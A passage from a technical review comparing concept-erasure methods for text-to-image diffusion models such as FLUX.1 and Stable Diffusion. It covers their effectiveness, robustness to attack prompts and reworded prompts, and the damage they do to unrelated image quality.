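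where $\tau$ is now a threshold and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Zhang and colleagues use $\tau=-15$ and $\gamma=3$. A prompt with $s=-10$ passes through unchanged. With $s=-40$, the correction adds $3\times 25 = 75$ along $\hat\delta$, and the new projection is 35. With $\gamma=1$ it would stop exactly at the threshold, so the standard setting pushes well past neutral and towards the anchor. The correction starts from zero at the threshold and grows gradually, whereas the one in Safe Latent Diffusion works almost like a switch.

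The threshold strongly affects both removal and retention. On FLUX.1, DVE reduced exposed body parts from 605 to 146, with a CLIP score of 30.04, against 30.87 for the unmodified model. When Zhang and colleagues applied a correction of strength 2 to every prompt regardless of $s$, only 22 remained, but the CLIP score fell to 24.83. With a threshold of 0 and $\gamma=3$, 52 remained and the score was 28.60. An operator can therefore choose between stronger removal and better retention without retraining.

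DVE was also the strongest of the four tested methods against attack prompts. Three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded in 5% to 16% of attempts against DVE, compared with 59% to 67% against EraseAnything and 95% to 98% against unmodified FLUX.1. This is probably because DVE responds to the velocity's direction, however the prompt is worded. But these attacks weren't optimised against DVE, and an attacker who knew how it worked could search for prompts that keep $s$ just above the threshold. EraseAnything's figures are also about twice the 29% that Fan and colleagues report for Ring-A-Bell, so attack rates from different papers can't be compared directly.

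When removing objects, DVE left the target recognisable in 3.3% of images, and a classifier still recognised other objects in 86.3%. The adapted Concept Ablation came close, with 4.2% and 81.6%, while ESD left the target recognisable in 26.3%. Concept Ablation can therefore remove some concepts from FLUX.1, despite its poor results on nudity.

The test on artistic styles is less informative. Even for unmodified FLUX.1, the classifier's top prediction was never "van Gogh", and his name was among its top five predictions for only 22% of the pictures. DVE reduced this to 10% and ESD to 8%. Either FLUX.1 doesn't imitate van Gogh very well, or the classifier doesn't recognise its imitations. In both cases, the low starting rate makes it hard to tell good removal methods from bad ones.

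The main drawback is slower generation. An image took 16.4 seconds instead of 5.5, as expected with three runs per step instead of one. Applying the correction only in the first 8 of 28 steps cut this to 8.6 seconds but left 212 exposed body parts. Zhang and colleagues also tried computing the direction in advance from two example prompts. That removed nearly all of the extra time but left 226 exposed body parts and made the images worse, presumably because the right direction depends on the picture being generated.

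### Removing part of the value vectors

Uni-AdaVD intervenes inside the attention layers, but it also leaves the weights unchanged. For each text token, it removes the part of the value vector that points in the target's direction. If $v$ is the token's value vector and $\hat v$ the target's, the result is

$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{\hat v\cdot v}{\hat v\cdot\hat v}\,\hat v$$

With $\delta=1$, $v'$ is perpendicular to $\hat v$, so it has no component in the target's direction. In the two-number example used for negative prompts, van Gogh was (0.2, 1) and a prompt that mentioned him gave (1, 0.9). If we treat these as value vectors, the fraction is $1.1/1.04 = 1.06$ and the result is (0.79, −0.16). The wheat-field component falls from 1 to 0.79 because the van Gogh vector also has a wheat-field component of 0.2. This method subtracts only as much of the target as the value vector contains,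 whereas a negative prompt subtracts a fixed amount and can overshoot.

Removing the full overlap from every word would also damage words that are only slightly related to the target. Zhou and colleagues therefore let $\delta$ depend on the similarity:

$$\delta = \frac{a}{1+\exp\!\big(-p\,(\cos(\hat v, v) - \epsilon_\ell)\big)}$$

Here $a$ is the maximum strength, $p$ controls how abruptly the strength changes, and $\epsilon_\ell$ is the threshold for layer $\ell$. For example, with $a=1$, $p=20$ and a threshold of 0.5, a word with a similarity of 0.7 gets a $\delta$ of 0.98, and one with a similarity of 0.3 gets 0.02. Each layer has its own threshold because layers differ in how well they separate the target from other concepts.

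The method calculates its target vector $\hat v$ differently depending on the text encoder. With CLIP, it uses the vector at the subject's last token if the concept is a named thing. For a concept like nudity, it averages the vectors from that token to the end token. With T5, it averages the vectors of all the real words. It then passes the result through the layer's own value matrix to get $\hat v$.

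AdaVD, an earlier version of Uni-AdaVD, built the target vector in a way designed only for CLIP. It reduced nudity detections by 79% in Stable Diffusion 3, close to Uni-AdaVD's 83%, but by only 37% in FLUX.1, where Uni-AdaVD reduced them by 68%. Stable Diffusion 3 receives token embeddings from both CLIP and T5, while FLUX.1 receives them only from T5. These results are consistent with T5 needing a different way of locating the target, but they don't prove it, because Uni-AdaVD also introduced the separate thresholds for each layer, which may explain some of the improvement.

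EraseAnything removed more nudity than Uni-AdaVD on both transformers, but it also changed ordinary pictures more. On FLUX.1, its LPIPS perceptual distance (multiplied by 100) was 39.8, compared with 30.8 for Uni-AdaVD. For broader kinds of content, Uni-AdaVD was much less effective on FLUX.1 than on the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It reduced the share of images classified as violent from 38.2% to 4.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 23.8% to 12.0% on FLUX.1.

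One reason may be that Uni-AdaVD acts only on FLUX.1's 19 dual-stream blocks. Zhou and colleagues skip the other 38 because text and image information is closely mixed there. CLIP's pooled embedding also reaches all the blocks without passing through the text values. Z-Image's backbone has no dual-stream blocks, but an engineer could apply the projection to the text tokens alone, much as Z-Erase does with its weight changes. It is unclear whether this would work, since the image information in those tokens might bring the concept back.

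### Negative prompts in distilled models

A user might expect to avoid all this with a negative prompt. But many fast transformers, including the public FLUX.1 [dev], no longer use classifier-free guidance when they generate an image. Their developers trained them by guidance distillation, in which a student model learns to produce in one run what a teacher model produces in two. With $v_\varnothing$ and $v_c$ for the teacher's predictions without and with the prompt, the student learns

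$$w_c \approx v_\varnothing + s\,(v_c - v_\varnothing)$$

Running the model once per step instead of twice halves the work, but the sampler no longer makes the separate unprompted prediction that a negative prompt would replace. DVE added two runs per step and tripled the running time, so the unmodified model must have been using only one.

An operator can still run the student twice, with the prompt and the negative prompt, and combine the results with a second guidance scale $r$. The guidance that training built into the student then multiplies with the new one:

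$$r\,w_+ - (r-1)\,w_- \approx v_\varnothing + rs\,(v_+ - v_\varnothing) - (r-1)s\,(v_- - v_\varnothing)$$

At $s=3.5$, an ordinary negative prompt has a strength of $s-1 = 2.5$, and the main prompt has a strength of 3.5. Matching that 2.5 with the student requires $r=1.71$, which raises the main prompt's strength to 6. Excessive guidance tends to give harsh, oversaturated pictures. FLUX.1 takes $s$ as an input, so an operator can lower it to compensate, but a student trained at one fixed scale doesn't allow this. Running the student twice also gives up the speed that distillation was meant to provide.

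Very short sampling runs also cause problems for negative prompts. In Ban and colleagues' experiments, a negative prompt took effect only several steps into a 30-step run. Z-Image Turbo needs only nine steps and some other models need four, so much of the composition may be settled before the negative prompt takes effect.

Value sign flip (VSF), presented at ICLR 2026, moves the subtraction from the sampler into the attention layers. It adds the negative prompt's tokens to the attention operation and reverses the sign of their value vectors. If $P$ is the set of ordinary tokens and $N$ the set of tokens from the negative prompt, the basic output at image position $j$ is

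$$o_j = \sum_{k\in P} a_{jk}\,v_k - \sum_{k\in N} a_{jk}\,v_k$$

The attention weights $a_{jk}$ are still positive and sum to one over both sets. Suppose an image position scores "wheat" at 2 and "field" at 1, and the van Gogh entry is 0.3 in the value at "wheat" and 0 in the value at "field". The output's van Gogh entry is then $0.73 \times 0.3 = 0.22$. If we add "van Gogh" as a negative token with a score of 1 and an entry of 1, the weights become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The output entry falls to $0.58 \times 0.3 - 0.21 \times 1 = -0.04$, so the style is almost gone.

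In Stable Diffusion, the word "forget" could not cancel a concept this way because its value was the same whatever the target. VSF computes the value from the unwanted concept and reverses it, so the cancellation fits whichever concept the user names. The model still makes one prediction per step, but with a somewhat longer sequence. In joint attention, the reversed values could also affect the text tokens, so an implementation has to control which tokens may attend to them.

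### Which methods carry over

The table combines these results with the earlier ones for U-Nets and for edited text encoders. "Works" means the method clearly reduced the target in at least one published test, mostly of nudity, though it may still fail under attack. "Untested" means the combination is missing from these studies' main results.

| Method | U-Net (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 | Single-stream (Z-Image, HunyuanImage-3.0) |
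|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Works as published | Works after adaptation, but often weakly | Fails as published; works partly with masked updates |
| Concept Ablation | Works as published, weakly on nudity | Works after adaptation, better on objects than on nudity | Works partly with masked updates |
| UCE | Works as published | Works after adaptation; studies disagree about the damage | Removes nudity after adaptation, but badly damages other images |
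| MACE | Works as published | Works after adaptation on FLUX.1 | Works with masked updates |
| CLIP edited with HiRM | Works as published | Works partly on FLUX.1 without adaptation | Not applicable to Z-Image, which has no CLIP |
| EraseAnything | Untested | Works as published on FLUX.1 and after adaptation on Stable Diffusion 3 | Fails as published; works partly with masked updates |
| EraseAnything++ | Untested | Works as published on FLUX.1 | Untested |
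| Z-Erase | Untested | Untested | Works as published on nudity and styles, weakly on objects |
| Differential Vector Erasure | Untested | Works as published on FLUX.1 | Untested |
| Uni-AdaVD | Works as published | Works as published | Untested |

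## Whether removal deletes the concept or only its link to the words

Researchers usually call a concept removed when it stops appearing for the prompts they test. The denoiser may have lost the ability to produce the concept, such as van Gogh's style (deletion), or it may still be able to produce it, but no longer in response to the usual words (disconnection). *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "destruction-based removal" and "guidance-based avoidance", adopted from earlier work, for the same distinction.

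Deletion and disconnection predict the same result for the target's name, but different results for other inputs.

| Input to the edited model | After deletion | After disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| The target's name | Target absent | Target absent |
| A synonym | Target absent | Target may return if the edit didn't cover that word |
| A description without the name | Only the features that the description mentions | Target may return with features nobody mentioned |
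| A picture of the target | At most a rough copy of that picture | Target may return in new poses and scenes |

The last row applies to systems with an image adapter, which turns a picture into vectors that the denoiser receives through cross-attention alongside the text. The wording tests below use only text, so they don't check that row's prediction.

An edit to the text encoder can only disconnect a concept from the words for it, and UCE, which changes only the key and value matrices, does little more. A method that trains the rest of the denoiser, such as ESD-u, could in principle delete a concept, but we need tests to find out whether it does. Stress tests have recovered removed concepts from several edited models, so a concept's absence from ordinary images is weak evidence that it was deleted.

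### Mario with and without his name

Pham and colleagues removed the video-game character Mario from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using UCE, ESD and three newer methods (AP, AGE and ACE) that also train the denoiser's predictions. A vision-language model compared each image with a picture of Mario and rated the resemblance, which the table gives on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | "A photo of Mario" | Mario with Princess Peach | Description without his name |
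|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6 | 17.3 | 77.3 |
| ESD | 9.8 | 17.9 | 48.5 |
| AP | 6.1 | 15.1 | 38.1 |
| AGE | 7.4 | 11.9 | 15.4 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

UCE nearly eliminated Mario when the prompt named him, but a description of a short Italian plumber with a moustache, a red hat and blue overalls, in Nintendo's style, brought back a strong likeness. We would expect this if UCE had removed the link between the name and the concept without deleting the concept itself.

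The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because Pham and colleagues don't give the unedited model's scores. The description also specifies most of Mario's costume, so a model that had never seen him might produce a partial likeness. Testing a model trained without pictures of Mario would show how much of the score comes from the description alone. ACE's score of 1.4 shows that removal can extend well beyond the name, though ACE may be blocking moustached plumbers in general.

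Even when the prompt names the removed object, the surrounding words can affect how well the removal works. Pham and colleagues removed five kinds of object at once and counted how often the target was missing from a classifier's top five guesses. With ESD, it was missing for 93.4% of plain prompts such as "Image of Cassette Player", but for only 64.4% of prompts that added a setting, such as a stage floor during band practice. UCE's results varied much less, between 86.0% and 93.4% across all five kinds of prompt.

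Their remedy, Diversified Unlearning, trains on the name in many contexts. If $k$ is a context such as "waving", the removal loss becomes

$$L = \mathbb{E}_k\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,k+c_{\text{target}}) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,k+c_{\text{anchor}})\big\|^2$$

where the plus sign means that the two phrases form one prompt and $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights. The edited model should therefore treat "Henry Cavill waving" as the original treated "a man waving". When Pham and colleagues removed ten celebrities at once, adding contexts reduced the remaining resemblance by between a third and just over a half, depending on the method. With ESD, it also improved the removal of objects in a setting from 64.4% to 86.4%, but removal for the plain prompts fell from 93.4% to 69.2%. The edit still depended on the kind of wording it was trained on.

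Pham and colleagues hypothesise that their training brings a method closer to deleting the concept, but the results for the Mario descriptions give little support for this. Resemblance fell for AP (from 38.1 to 33.8) and AGE (from 15.4 to 9.4), but rose for UCE (from 77.3 to 84.6), ESD (from 48.5 to 59.1) and ACE (from 1.4 to 5.3). The added contexts all appear with Mario's name, so there is no strong reason to expect the training to work on prompts that omit it.

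UCE has no training prompts to vary, so the experiment instead mixed 0.1% of a related phrase's vector, such as "a man", into the vectors at the celebrity's name. With ten celebrities, this lowered the resemblance score from 4.5 to 2.8. Mixing in random noise lowered it about as much, to 2.9, and preserved other celebrities better, so the improvement can't depend on giving UCE a fuller description of the concept.

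### Terms for the same thing

*CRCE* tests removal with "coreferences", terms that lead to the same concept. For Donald Trump, one is "The 45th President of the United States". For each of 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities, a language model generated 15 coreferences and 15 neighbouring concepts to preserve. Ten terms from each list were available for training and five were for testing. A vision-language model then checked whether each image showed the concept in question. For the objects, the table gives the percentage of images that did. Its last two columns use only the test terms.

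| Method | Target's own name | Other terms for the target | Neighbouring concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 83.3 | 91.6 | 80.6 |
| ESD-x | 3.3 | 39.9 | 69.9 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 4.0 | 50.5 | 25.9 |
| MACE | 2.1 | 9.1 | 68.8 |
| CRCE | 1.3 | 26.3 | 79.6 |

ESD-x and Forget-Me-Not almost eliminated the target concept when the prompt used its name, but it still appeared in 40% to 50% of images when the prompt used another term. Many of these terms are subtypes rather than synonyms, such as "Siamese cat" for "cat". These results are still evidence that removal disconnects the concept from its name rather than deleting it, because a model that draws a Siamese cat can evidently still draw a cat.

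One might try to cover the missing terms by editing every text vector near the target's. In CLIP, however, "dog" is closer to "cat" (a distance of 0.42) than to "guide dog" (0.54). CRCE therefore takes its terms from the language model and adds two sums to ESD's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ESD}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'} w_{c'}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(c') - \epsilon_{\text{ESD}}\big\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} w_r\big\|\epsilon_\theta(r) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(r)\big\|^2$$

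The first sum trains the model's prediction for each other term $c'$ towards $\epsilon_{\text{ESD}}$, which ESD uses as the training target for the name. The second keeps the prediction for each neighbour $r$ as it was. The weights $w$ run from 0.2 to 1 and reflect the language model's confidence that a term belonged on its list. Each training step uses five other terms and three neighbours.

CRCE left the target recognisable in 12.8% of images prompted with terms from the training list and 26.3% of those prompted with new terms. The removal therefore generalises to words outside the list, but less completely. MACE left the target recognisable in only 9.1% of images prompted with new terms, but it also lost more neighbouring concepts.

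The results for people and characters are less informative because the indirect terms usually failed even with the unedited model, which produced the right celebrity in only 17.9% of images and the right character in 30.1%. CRCE reduced these figures to 1.3% and 7.5%.

### Thousands of prompts for each concept

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a much larger set of prompts. The targets were ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten fictional characters and three kinds of unsafe content, with 16,000 prompts for each target. About 10,000 of these are varied requests for the target, which a language model wrote from lists of the target's attributes. The first three columns give the percentage of these requests that still produced the target. For the last column, the prompts used 100 dictionary words per target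 that CLIP rates as closely related to it, and the column gives the percentage of images that showed what the word refers to.

| Method | Characters | Styles | Unsafe content | Related words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 | 59.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 34.9 | 21.3 | 33.9 | 50.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 33.0 | 41.3 | 43.8 | 52.8 |
| ESD | 4.7 | 9.8 | 34.3 | 26.0 |
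| UCE | 3.4 | 36.3 | 60.3 | 53.5 |
| Selective Amnesia | 16.3 | 19.9 | 32.7 | 13.1 |
| Receler | 2.6 | 3.8 | 27.2 | 31.6 |
| MACE | 5.0 | 19.6 | 34.4 | 30.6 |

All seven methods reduced celebrities to below 10%. ESD, UCE, Receler and MACE also did well on characters, but no method brought unsafe content below 27%. Moon and colleagues suspect this is because so many different words can lead to unsafe content. Their attributes for violence include war, murder and bloodshed, so a prompt can describe a violent scene without the word "violence". The contrast was clearest for UCE, which removed characters almost completely but barely affected unsafe content, as we would expect from an edit attached to particular words.

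UCE also preserved related words better than any other method here, but in CRCE's tests only 14.6% of neighbouring objects survived UCE. Both benchmarks deliberately chose close neighbours, so different UCE settings are a likely explanation for the gap. CRCE's figure is therefore a poor guide to UCE in general.

Moon and colleagues also translated 1,000 prompts per concept into five European languages. Translation didn't generally undo the removals, but this is a weak test for named targets because "Mickey Mouse" stays much the same in French or German. Unsafe content is a better test because the important words change. MACE cut the rate of unsafe content from 64.7% to 34.4% in English, but in translation the edited model's rate was 35.4%, compared with 32.2% for the unedited model. The other six methods reduced unsafe content, relative to the unedited model, at least as much in translation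 as in English. But after MACE removed unsafe content, the model's images also matched ordinary COCO captions less well than after any other method, so the classifier may have mislabeled damaged pictures.

Removing Pikachu, a yellow cartoon animal, also affected bananas. The unedited model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten images, compared with two after editing with ESD and one with Receler. MACE's example still had the shape of a banana but the wrong colour. An edit to the route from words to images could cause this damage without deleting yellow things from the denoiser, because the related words, including "banana", were chosen for their similarity to "Pikachu" in CLIP.

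### Training on pairs of images

If no list of words covers a concept, a method could learn from pictures of it instead. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) does this for nudity and violence. Training a model to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest could also make it worse at drawing women and forests, so the method pairs each such picture with an edited copy in which the woman is dressed but the rest stays much the same.

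The method makes the copy by adding some noise to the unwanted picture, which hides its details but leaves its rough composition. The model then removes the noise while being guided away from "naked" and towards "dressed". Changing only the word in the prompt would often change the person or background too, so the two pictures wouldn't isolate the difference the model should learn.

Training uses preference optimisation, a technique that teaches a model to favour one output over another. Let $x^+$ be the safe picture and $x^-$ the unwanted one. For each picture $x$, compare the noise-prediction errors of the edited and original models:

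$$\Delta(x) = \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2 - \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the edited model has become worse at reconstructing the picture. The loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big[\Delta(x^+)-\Delta(x^-)\big]\Big) + \lambda\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_T)-\epsilon_\theta(x_T)\big\|^2$$

where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. (The published formula has a plus sign where $\Delta(x^-)$ needs a minus, which must be a misprint.) Both models are the same before training, so $\Delta$ is zero for both pictures and the first term is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Suppose that training improves the error on the safe picture by 0.01 and worsens it on the unwanted one by 0.05. With $\beta = 50$, chosen for illustration, the first term becomes $-\log\sigma(3) = 0.05$. A change that affects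 both pictures equally, such as getting worse at forests, cancels out and gains nothing.

The second term keeps the two models' predictions the same for pure noise, $x_T$. It doesn't apply to partly denoised images, where it could preserve the features that training is meant to remove.

Park, Yun and colleagues train the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that process the image and leave the cross-attention layers unchanged. A half-finished picture of a naked figure passes through the altered layers whatever wording led to it. Removal should therefore depend less on the text encoder than it does in ESD-u, which trains similar layers but only in response to a prompt that names the target.

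The text encoder still has some influence, because the unwanted training pictures are generated from prompts. If "naked" produces only a narrow range of pictures, the training may miss other forms of nudity. Violence was too varied for a single edit, so the method trains separate LoRA modules for blood, suffering, guns and horror and then merges them. Choosing those four categories also defines what counts as violence.

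Park, Yun and colleagues report that their model resisted several kinds of attack without losing much quality on unrelated subjects. This result supports training on images, although it can't prove that the concept was deleted. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) supports the same general idea with a different method, which uses generated pictures of the target together with its text. On 4,703 I2P prompts, this method reduced detections of exposed female breasts from 165 to 11, compared with 67 for ESD. This suggests that pictures contain useful information that the name lacks, but the test prompts were still text.

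### Damage to composition

A model can also stop producing a target because it has become worse at generating images in general. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Erasure or Erosion?* after removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 methods or variants. They used T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that covers colours, shapes, counts and spatial relations. Its prompts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog", are unrelated to nudity. They also removed only the nudity from 200 nudity prompts, changing "a naked man" to "a man", and scored how well the images matched the rewritten prompts.

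The table shows nine of the 17. The two middle columns give the change relative to the unedited model.

| Method | Nudity prompts without nudity | Composition | Rewritten prompts | FID (unedited: 17.87) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% | 18.04 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% | 18.82 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% | 17.96 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% | 18.34 |
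| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% | 18.49 |
| ADV | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −74.4% | 22.97 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% | 73.11 |

EraseDiff's perfect removal score reflects a general collapse in the model's ability to generate images. ADV's damage is harder to notice. Its FID is close to the original model's, so its images look normal as a set, but its composition score fell by more than a third. In the examples, it often left out the first object in the prompt.

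Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removal and composition. The extreme cases fit this, but ACE and ResAlign-u removed at least 99.5% of the nudity and kept nearly all of their composition scores, while MACE removed less and lost more of its score. The choice of method evidently matters as much as the strength of removal. ACE and ResAlign-u lost 11% to 15% on the rewritten prompts, so the damage was greater close to the target.

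An average can also obscure specific losses. On GenEval, the model still drew single objects as well as the original after UCE, but its score for two objects in one picture fell from 0.351 to 0.268, and after ESD it fell to 0.240. The large percentage losses for spatial position are small in absolute terms, because the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored only 0.033.

### Removing concepts one after another

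A provider will probably receive removal requests over time. Lee and colleagues simulated a series of requests by removing 12 styles, or 12 objects, from the Stable Diffusion model in UnlearnCanvas. They used Concept Ablation and a newer method, SculpMem, each in two ways. In the sequential version, they started each removal from the previously edited model. In the simultaneous version, they went back to the original model for each new request and removed all the targets so far together.

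After one removal, both methods worked well. As sequential removals accumulated, the targets stayed absent, but the model rapidly lost other styles and objects, and after 12 removals it no longer produced meaningful pictures. Simultaneous removal preserved much more, but training takes longer with every request because it repeats all the earlier removals.

Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to the distance between the edited weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta^*$. This distance grew sharply with each sequential removal but stayed nearly constant with simultaneous removal. If $L_r$ is the loss on everything the model should retain, a second-order approximation gives

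$$\big|L_r(\theta)-L_r(\theta^*)\big| \le \|\nabla L_r(\theta^*)\|\,\|\theta-\theta^*\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|H\|\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the original weights. Staying close to the original therefore limits the damage. But the inequality gives only an upper limit, so a large change needn't be harmful if it goes in a direction that other concepts don't use.

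Lee and colleagues' remedies use both ideas. Some keep the weights closer to the original, for example by penalising large changes, updating only the weights most important to the target, or merging separately edited models. These helped most with content unlike the target, such as objects when styles were removed. Other styles were still hard to preserve, and the closer a style's text vector was to the target's, the less well it was preserved. Lee and colleagues therefore also restrict each update to directions perpendicular to those that similar concepts use. This preserved related styles and objects substantially better, and combining it with the other remedies worked better still.
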